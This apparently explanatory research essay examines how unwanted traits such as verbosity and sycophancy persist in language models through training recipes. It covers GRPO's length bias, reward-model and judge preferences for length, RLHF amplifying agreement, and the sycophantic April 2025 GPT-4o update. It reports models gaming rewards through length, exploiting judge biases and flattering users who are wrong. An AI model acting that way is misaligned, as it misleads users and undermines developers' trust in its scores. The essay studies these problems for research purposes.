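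A more expensive case involved a legal problem instead of a behavioural one. SwallowMath, a set of mathematical web pages rewritten by Llama models, worked well in trials, but its licence carried restrictions. The team therefore had a different model, Qwen3, rewrite the same kind of pages with the same instructions. The replacement raised the MATH score by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, although the trial of the original used fewer tokens than the standard 5 billion. A similar replacement for a coding dataset, tested with 5 billion tokens, raised the HumanEval score by only 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. The loss from separation, *g* − *g*′, can therefore range from less than zero to about half the benefit, and it is hard to predict before building the replacement.

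### Combinations that nobody tests

The retention model treats *g* and *h* as fixed properties of one component. In practice they depend on the rest of the recipe.

During Olmo 3's development, the same set of responses hurt a model under one training algorithm and helped it under another. Fine-tuning a development model directly on responses from Qwen3 32B, a strong model, lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Pairing those responses with much worse ones from a tiny model, and training on the contrast with DPO, instead raised the score to 72.9.

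Benefits don't simply add up, either. In an experiment with the Instruct model, one type of preference pair raised the average from 51.9 to 57.4, and another raised it to 57.6. Using both raised it to 60.4, below the 63.1 expected if the two gains were independent.

Unwanted traits could interact in the same way, and testing one component at a time would miss these interactions. Ten optional components allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 recipes. Testing the basic recipe and each component alone takes 11 runs, and testing every pair takes another 45. A trait that appears only when three particular components are present would still go unnoticed unless the final recipe included all three and somebody looked for the trait.

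Developers run far fewer than 1,024 full trials. For preference tuning, the Olmo team compared nine hand-made mixes of prompts. A full search was too expensive for reinforcement learning, so they tested datasets one by one on an intermediate model, tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics, and occasionally ran the whole mixture to check that it was stable. They chose the mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter one.

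OpenAI suspects that changes in its April 2025 update that had each "looked beneficial individually" may together have helped make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but that evaluation could have caught the interaction only with a test for sycophancy.

### Hitchhiking in software and culture

Computer scientists encountered hitchhiking in genetic algorithms, programs that search for good solutions by imitating evolution. A typical genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings of ones and zeros, scores them, copies the better ones, and makes new strings by swapping segments and occasionally flipping bits.

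In the early 1990s, researchers designed a family of test problems called Royal Road functions, which they expected genetic algorithms to solve well. *Learning to Generate Genotypes with Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version with 128 bits, divided into 16 blocks of eight. A block scores 8 points if all of its bits are correct and zero otherwise. In principle, if one string had completed the first block and another the second, swapping segments could produce a string with both.

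In practice, the first string to complete a block leaves so many copies that it takes over the population, and the wrong bits elsewhere in it spread too. Correct bits that other strings had in those positions disappear. The effect is greatest close to the favoured block, as on a chromosome. Mitchell and colleagues called this hitchhiking a serious bottleneck for the algorithm.

A much simpler program, which flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless the score falls, had already beaten the genetic algorithm on one of these problems. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest (1993), in *When will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing*, asked what it would take to reverse that result. They analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that draws fresh random strings and saves each completed block as soon as it appears, without the bits around it. A random block of eight bits is right once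 in 256 draws, so the expected number of draws needed to complete all 16 blocks is roughly

$$256 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{16}\right) \approx 865$$

The bit-flipping program needs more than sixteen times as many steps, because each flip can affect only one block. Combining partial solutions therefore works very well if no unwanted bits come with them.

This suggests a drawback that the retention model leaves out. When developers choose a whole recipe and start every later recipe from it, they inherit its unwanted traits and also lose the alternatives to its weaker components. A better preference dataset may have belonged to a recipe they rejected for other reasons. Developers can limit this loss by testing components outside the recipe they came from, as the Olmo team did in its small trials.

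Human culture offers another precedent. *Cultural hitchhiking on the wave of advance of beneficial technologies* (Ackland et al., 2007) presents a mathematical model of how useful technologies such as farming spread across a landscape. Farmers can feed more people from the same land, so their population grows and spreads. Their language spreads with them, even if it has no advantage over the languages it replaces.

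The language stops spreading when the people already living in a region take up farming themselves. In the model, this tends to happen at the edge of poorer land, where the farmers' advance stalls for a while. The local population then grows and can resist the newcomers, which leaves a lasting boundary between two cultures with the same technology but different languages.

The equivalent in training is to copy a method without copying its products. A developer who fine-tunes on the outputs of another company's model may pick up that model's unintended traits along with its skills. A developer who learns how the other company built its data and builds a new set the same way is more likely to get only the skills. The replacement for SwallowMath was partly built this way, but a different language model generated the text, and that model has unintended traits of its own.

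### Where the analogy fails

Genes have a fixed order on a chromosome, and recombination separates any two of them at a fairly stable rate, but recipe components have no such order or rate. If flattery comes from one dataset and mathematical skill from another, a developer can delete the first and keep the second, however long the two have been used together. Traits are much harder to separate within a single dataset, where the useful and unwanted properties occur in the same sentences. In this respect, a recipe is more like a loose collection of DNA stretches, each corresponding to a dataset and never recombining internally.

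Training recipes also have no counterpart to the recombination fraction *c*, which geneticists use to calculate how fast an association decays. The association between Tülu 3's data and the stray chat markers ended as soon as the team saw the test scores. The contrast between a more and a less sycophantic writer in Olmo 3's preference data lasted until release, and outside researchers traced it afterwards. Whether an association breaks depends mostly on whether someone notices it and cares, so the equations of the 1974 model can't predict how long a trait will last in a series of models.

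Unlike natural selection, developers can act before a trait appears. While preparing chat data for reinforcement learning, the Olmo team found that role-playing conversations were heavily concentrated on a few fictional characters. One, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in about 58,000 examples. The team capped every character at ten. They also filtered other developers' names out of training responses, because text written by one model can pass that model's traits to another.

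Unlike a child, a model trained from another model's weights inherits what its parent learned. Developers can also average the weights of two models. The final 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model descends from two midtraining runs that the team merged this way. Recombination gives a child one version or another of each stretch of DNA, but averaging blends all the weights, so there is no reason to expect averaging to separate a trait cleanly from a benefit.

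Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, tested the idea of model families on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. They treated the descriptive data attached to each model, such as its licence, language and task, as a kind of DNA. Models in the same family resembled each other, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. If mutation were slow and random, the parent and child should be more alike, since only one set of changes separates them, while two sets separate the siblings. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and tend to go in the same direction. For example, descendants often drop support for several languages and list only English. The data describe the models but don't measure their behaviour, so they are not direct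 evidence about flattery or reward hacking. They do suggest that developers' shared goals can matter as much as ancestry, and that two related models may have the same trait because their developers made the same change.

Developers choose among only a few models, so chance has a large influence, as it does in any small population. The team compared four learning rates during supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Think model, and ran reinforcement learning from two candidates for the Instruct model. The two midtraining runs that the team merged differed only in their random seeds, yet they scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the one worse at mathematics was better at coding.

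Model traits that depend on many recipe components at once still resemble genetic traits, since many genes can affect one trait and genes can interact, which geneticists call epistasis. But the simple model of a neutral allele beside a beneficial one assumes that each has a fixed effect. Olmo 3's preference data badly violates that assumption because it can be harmful or helpful depending on the training algorithm.

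### Is selective breeding a closer comparison?

Many of these objections apply to natural selection but not to breeding. Breeders choose parents with a goal in mind, control the surroundings, and can reject an animal for any trait they can see. Developers do much the same with rewards, datasets and release decisions. Training is also more precise than breeding, because each update adjusts the model's parameters in a direction that should improve the training objective, while a breeder must wait for useful variation to appear.

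This comparison makes hitchhiking look less likely for visible traits, but breeders also spread traits they didn't intend to. Purebred Dalmatians carried a gene variant that raises uric acid and can cause bladder stones, and selection for the breed's spots may have helped to spread it. Breeders couldn't remove the variant by choosing among purebred Dalmatians, because practically all of them had two copies. In 1973 the geneticist Robert Schaible crossed a Dalmatian with a pointer, which had the normal version, and bred the descendants back to Dalmatians for generations. Similarly, if a developer's candidate models all share one preference dataset, choosing among them won't help much, and the developer has to bring in an alternative from outside.

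Belyaev's foxes are the most famous case of breeding for one trait and getting others. In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out, in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, that the foxes came from fur farms rather than the wild, which the usual story leaves out. The farms' stock went back to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Spotted coats and some of the other supposed by-products of tameness already existed there decades before Belyaev began.

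The traits could still have become more common because of selection for tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who continued the experiment after Belyaev's death, published counts in 1999 comparing the tame foxes with ordinary farm foxes. A white patch on the head occurred in 12.4% of the tame foxes and 0.7% of the others, but the figures for floppy ears were only 0.23% and 0.17%. Chance could have contributed even to the large increase in white patches, because the experiment started with only about 130 foxes.

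The same checks apply to a new model that flatters its users. Its predecessor may already have done so, in which case the latest component didn't introduce the flattery. If the flattery has increased, training without that component, using several random seeds, would help to show whether the component or chance caused the increase.

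## Why did answers grow longer as benchmark scores rose?

Length is the easiest unwanted trait to measure, but excess length is harder to judge because some questions need long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. Some ask for a single fact, some ask for one line of code, and others are so vague that the best reply is a brief request for clarification. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer and counted how many extra characters a model used. Asked to name the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, while Gemini 3 Pro added the planet's diameter and the number of Earths that would fit inside it.

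Newer models were only slightly more verbose overall. Across the 76 models, the correlation between verbosity and release date was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least verbose, with a typical excess of 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Verbosity also depended on the request. GPT-5.2 typically added 190 characters when the prompt was vague and 21 when it asked for a line of code. The test covered models available at the end of 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

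Models also over-answer harder questions. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares their answers about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips, with the accepted answers to the same questions. It classes 65.7% of the models' answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the accepted ones, often because they include multiple alternative solutions. The paper also found the models' answers more readable, which may help explain why people prefer them.

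Neither study traced the cause. Other research suggests three possible causes: preference data in which longer answers win, judges that favour length, and the division by answer length in the GRPO training algorithm.

### Preference data in which longer answers win

The main evidence on preference data comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which studied three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, labelled by humans. Stack contains technical answers, labelled by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations, labelled automatically. The longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure of 58% for a set of dialogues from Anthropic.

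A reward model can turn this slight imbalance into a strong preference. When Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72. The reward model had learned little from most pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) that collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because the new data would contain the same association. However, Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose steadily with length for short answers, then levelled off, and sometimes dipped slightly for very long ones.

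Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped the answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. Answers in the same range were similar in length, so any gain there must have come from something else.

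| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the untrained model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the untrained model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

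For WebGPT, almost the entire gain came from writing longer answers. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewarded answers for being close to a target length (last row), a panel of simulated annotators rated the resulting models about as good as the normally trained ones.

Training for length must have changed more than the length of the answers, because the annotators didn't simply prefer longer ones. The longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model won only 48% of the time, although these answers were longer (141 tokens) than those from the length-only training (118 tokens). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, discouraged repetition and left more detailed descriptions as the easiest way to add words.

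They also tried to break the association between length and preference by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where length and quality were only correlated. Answers there averaged 148 tokens and beat those from normal training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model trained on balanced data still favoured longer answers, and the model trained with it lost more comparisons than it won. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

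Once a reward model scores long answers more highly, reinforcement learning directly selects for length. Developers unintentionally carry this wordiness over to the next model when they keep the preference data because it improves the answers.

### Judges and leaderboards that favour length

A judge with the same preference can affect which version a developer releases. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams used, gives a model 805 instructions and asks another language model to compare each answer with one from a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the score was easy to influence. Against its own ordinary answers, the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

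Their correction, introduced in 2024, is a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}(\text{model} + \text{length difference} + \text{instruction})$$

The first term represents the model's general quality, the second how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and the third how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero after fitting the formula gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. The same two instructions then gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

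The correction moved one older version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, up 20 places. Open models trained with human feedback dropped the most. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that such models had exploited the bias, since their developers could use AlpacaEval as a target.

The correction is a regression, so it needs data with enough variation in answer length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that it may be inaccurate for a model that always writes long answers, because there are no short answers to show how the judge would have rated them. The correction also cannot distinguish padding from useful detail.

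### A division in the training algorithm

Answers can also grow longer when a fixed rule checks them rather than a judge. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's weight by its length in tokens. In the first section's example, where two of eight answers were correct, the weight on each token is as follows.

| Answer | Weight before division | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer |
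|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in the short one gets. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a modified algorithm, Dr. GRPO, that divides by the same constant for every answer. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right. With Dr. GRPO, every token in a wrong answer in this example starts with a weight of −0.25, however long the answer is.

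Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Answers became longer with both algorithms as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing even after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test benchmarks while maintaining accuracy. The comparison suggests that GRPO's division by answer length may explain some of the growth in the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Many people had taken that growth as a sign of better reasoning.

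Dividing by length predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula does not include it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every block of text has the same length and dividing by that length is harmless. If they are right, programmers reused code that made training more stable, and it also introduced a length bias.

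Other experiments suggest that penalizing wrong answers makes outputs longer. According to *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong answers than when it used only correct ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that penalties for wrong answers were the sole cause of the early growth in length on Countdown, a number puzzle. That growth depended on dividing by the standard deviation, though.

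Results from a much larger model seem to contradict Liu and colleagues. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model without the division by length because they wanted to encourage longer reasoning. The reasoning became excessively long and repetitive, so they restored the division in the next stage to control it. One possible explanation is that the division pushes the lengths of correct and wrong answers in opposite directions, so its overall effect may depend on how often the model is right. But between the two stages, Tang and colleagues also retrained the model on shortened answers and removed the KL penalty, so their results do not isolate the effect of the division.

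### Higher scores without longer answers

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chat model could keep the gains from reinforcement learning without the extra length. They trained the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with a reward model, sampling eight answers to each prompt. They trained each model once with ordinary GRPO and once with group relative reward rescaling (GR³). The table gives the scores on two chat benchmarks and the average number of tokens per answer.

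| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers. GR³ raised the score slightly more while adding only seven tokens. Li and colleagues did not correct these scores for length, so any bias in the judge towards long answers should have helped GRPO. On the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, GRPO left the smaller model with a lower score than before training.

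GR³ multiplies each reward *R* by a factor that depends on the answer's length *ℓ* and the average length in its group, *ℓ̄*:

$$\hat{R} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

The constant *α* sets the strength of the penalty, and Li and colleagues used 0.33 for mathematics. A correct answer of average length then gets a reward of 1/1.33, or about 0.75, and one twice as long gets about 0.60. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up early. It is more common to subtract a length penalty from the reward, but this gives a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long wrong one. In Li and colleagues' tests, subtracting the penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

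For chat, GR³ used an *α* of just 0.00133. If two answers both have a reward of 0.9, but one is of average length and the other is twice as long, rescaling gives them about 0.8988 and 0.8976. The longer answer would still score higher if its original reward were 0.91. The penalty matters mainly when rewards are almost equal, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation and so magnifies small differences. The rewards in this experiment could not exceed 1, so they probably moved closer together as the answers improved. That would explain why length under GR³ first rose and then fell during training.

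Under GR³, the larger model gained 15.6 points with almost no change in average answer length, so the gain did not require the doubling that occurred under GRPO. This is good evidence that the added length was a side effect of the training recipe. The reward model is the most likely source, because the GRPO formula that Li and colleagues give does not divide by length. The smaller model's answers still grew by about a fifth under GR³, and some of that growth may have been useful.

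The average can also stay the same while some answers grow longer and others shorter. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so its original 1,171 tokens may have included padding that GR³ left in place. Since the experiment tracked only scores and length, it would not have shown whether the penalty shifted the bias to another trait, such as formatting.

### Padding and useful reasoning

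In mathematics, writing out the steps may explain both the longer answers and the higher scores, because it helps a model reach the right answer. Other text in the same solution may not improve accuracy at all. For example, *ENTRA* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B repeatedly checking conclusions it has already established.

Li and colleagues compare how two 1.5-billion-parameter models handle a question about which way a figure skater ends up facing if she starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The model trained with GR³ works out that this is six full turns plus 90 degrees, checks the direction once, and answers east. The model trained with GRPO also finds the 90 degrees, but it keeps rechecking and recalculating and never gives a final answer.

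Varying the penalty's strength helps show how much of the length is useful. The next table gives results for 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Training | Score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GR³, *α* = 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 |
| GR³, *α* = 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 |
| GR³, *α* = 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 |
| GR³, *α* = 0.20 | 45.1 | 10,174 |
| GR³, *α* = 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 |
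| GRPO | 39.6 | 13,054 |

Weakening the penalty by reducing *α* from 1.00 to 0.33 added about 2,100 tokens and 10 points, which suggests that the strongest penalty had suppressed useful reasoning. Reducing *α* further added another 2,400 tokens but no points. The best setting depends on the task. On one coding benchmark, a larger model trained with GR³ used about 30% fewer tokens than its GRPO counterpart but scored slightly lower (41.6 versus 42.4).

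Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found a similar pattern with other length penalties. They trained three small models at many penalty strengths and tested all three on mathematics and one on coding. Accuracy usually rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with a penalty scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without one scored 19.5% using more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, which did about as well or slightly better without a penalty.

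The extra tokens may still have been useful. Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. By this measure, the models kept improving with length even after the accuracy of individual answers had stopped rising. Longer reasoning made the correct answer the most common one on more problems, but it also spread more of the remaining samples across other answers. A developer whose product gives a single answer would do better to cut the extra reasoning, while one who takes a majority vote over many samples might want to keep it.

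## How did sycophancy stay in models whose makers did not want it?

Sycophancy is harder to measure than word use. Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the praise is undeserved, so researchers must first know the right answer. Developers have been clear that they don't want sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. In April 2025 the company nevertheless released a version of GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the version it brought back was also sycophantic.

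### Why agreement wins comparisons

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had trained with human feedback. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also gave warmer comments on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it.

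Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback was responsible for sycophancy using 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a regression predicted the crowdworkers' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

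The preference for agreement was therefore small, and it competed with a preference for the truth. Truthful answers lost out more often when the mistake was hard to spot. For 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues compared corrections with the most persuasive sycophantic answers they could find, each the best of 4,096 samples. The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not necessarily hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so some probably chose the sycophantic answer because it convinced them rather than because they liked flattery.

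Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3, the model adopted users' wrong answers and repeated their mistakes less often. Sycophancy fell further when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation the reward model was scoring. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so the earlier stages must have contributed.

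Some of the agreement that raters reward is with users who are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to record how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was correct. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other answer, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

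| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Wrong, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues studied, the margin was much larger for correct factual claims than for wrong moral ones. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly in the last row, where it was least appropriate. The choice of raters and the instructions they are given seem to matter a great deal.

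Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. They also point out that a dataset full of correct claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general, much as the model in the hint-following experiment learned from useful hints to copy wrong ones. This would be linkage, since adding examples of mistaken users and good corrections should weaken the association. But they only audited the labels and did not train a model on them, so they could not check how far the tendency to agree generalizes.

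### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. They consider a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and write *A* = 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and *A* = 0 for one that does not. They assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the usual objective, which is a high reward minus the KL penalty. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by

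$$w = \frac{e^{\beta r}}{Z}$$

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when the KL penalty is weaker. *Z* is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The change in the agreement rate is

$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation with a formula for *w* filled in, so developers can use it to predict how training will change a trait instead of only describing the change afterwards. They can estimate *w* before training by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them. The prediction assumes perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

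Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward 0.4 higher than every correction. At *β* = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, which raises the agreement rate to 39%. At *β* = 5 the rate rises to 76%. A slightly biased reward has less effect on a model that is already confident of the facts, because training reweights the answers the model already gives. If the model started out agreeing only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to just 1.5% at *β* = 1.

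In practice, rewards also vary among the agreeing answers and among the corrections. When optimisation is weak, only the averages matter, and agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections, a difference Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. When optimisation is strong, a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh this gap. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while one correction in ten gets 5 and the others get 0. Agreeing answers have the higher average, and at *β* = 0.1 agreement rises from 30% to 31%. At *β* = 1 it falls to 7%, because the few corrections with a reward of 5 become much more likely.

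A small bias among raters can produce a reward gap of 0.4. Developers often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the difference between two rewards equal to the log-odds that raters prefer the first answer to the second. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The rise from 30% to 76% could therefore have started with a rater bias of that size.

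Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create a gap between their average rewards. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the sign of that gap depends on the agreeing answers' average log-odds of winning those comparisons. The average win rate can be misleading. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average reward.

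Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. Users who give thumbs-up ratings in a chat product are rating answers to their own prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters' stress while they work is another source of bias, but they have no data on it yet.

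### Testing the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in real reward models using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

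On the remaining prompts the corrections scored higher, so optimisation should make a model less sycophantic there. The overall effect depends on both the number and the size of the score gaps in each direction. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions may also have changed the answers' style, and they did not control for length. Many reward models favour longer answers, so differences in length could have raised or lowered the estimate. Some of the prompts are also odd choices for a test of false beliefs. In one, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggests blue. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If the 30–40% figure includes those prompts, it is probably too high.

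The next experiment used best-of-N sampling with another model, this time without special instructions. As N increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. This result was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But scores for one model's scripted answers need not have predicted how another model's ordinary answers would shift. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it.

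Their proposed remedy is a penalty on agreement:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A$$

The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, and *λ* is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the example with the constant gap, *λ* would be 0.4 and the agreement rate would stay at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the trained models that meet this condition, theirs is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. They did not train a model with the penalty, so its effect on other abilities is unknown. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy already present in the starting model.

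Replacing human raters with an AI judge removes one source of bias but can introduce another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude Opus model to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on 20 such values, once with a rubric that emphasised the value and once with one that emphasised its opposite.

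After 1,000 steps, the emphasised version of every value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite, with averages of 39.9% and 36.9%. With a neutral judge, the average was 37.9%. The gap was only 0.3 percentage points after ten steps, and it was still growing at the end. The experiment shows that a developer who asks for supportiveness can directly select for agreement through a carelessly worded rubric. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately searched for values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

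### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case in a commercial product. The fullest account of events inside OpenAI is a New York Times report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, aiming to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried those on some of ChatGPT's users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, which had become an important measure of success for the product team.

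Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a last check of HH by hand. A member of the team told the newspaper that HH "felt off". It did too much to keep conversations going, and it praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April.

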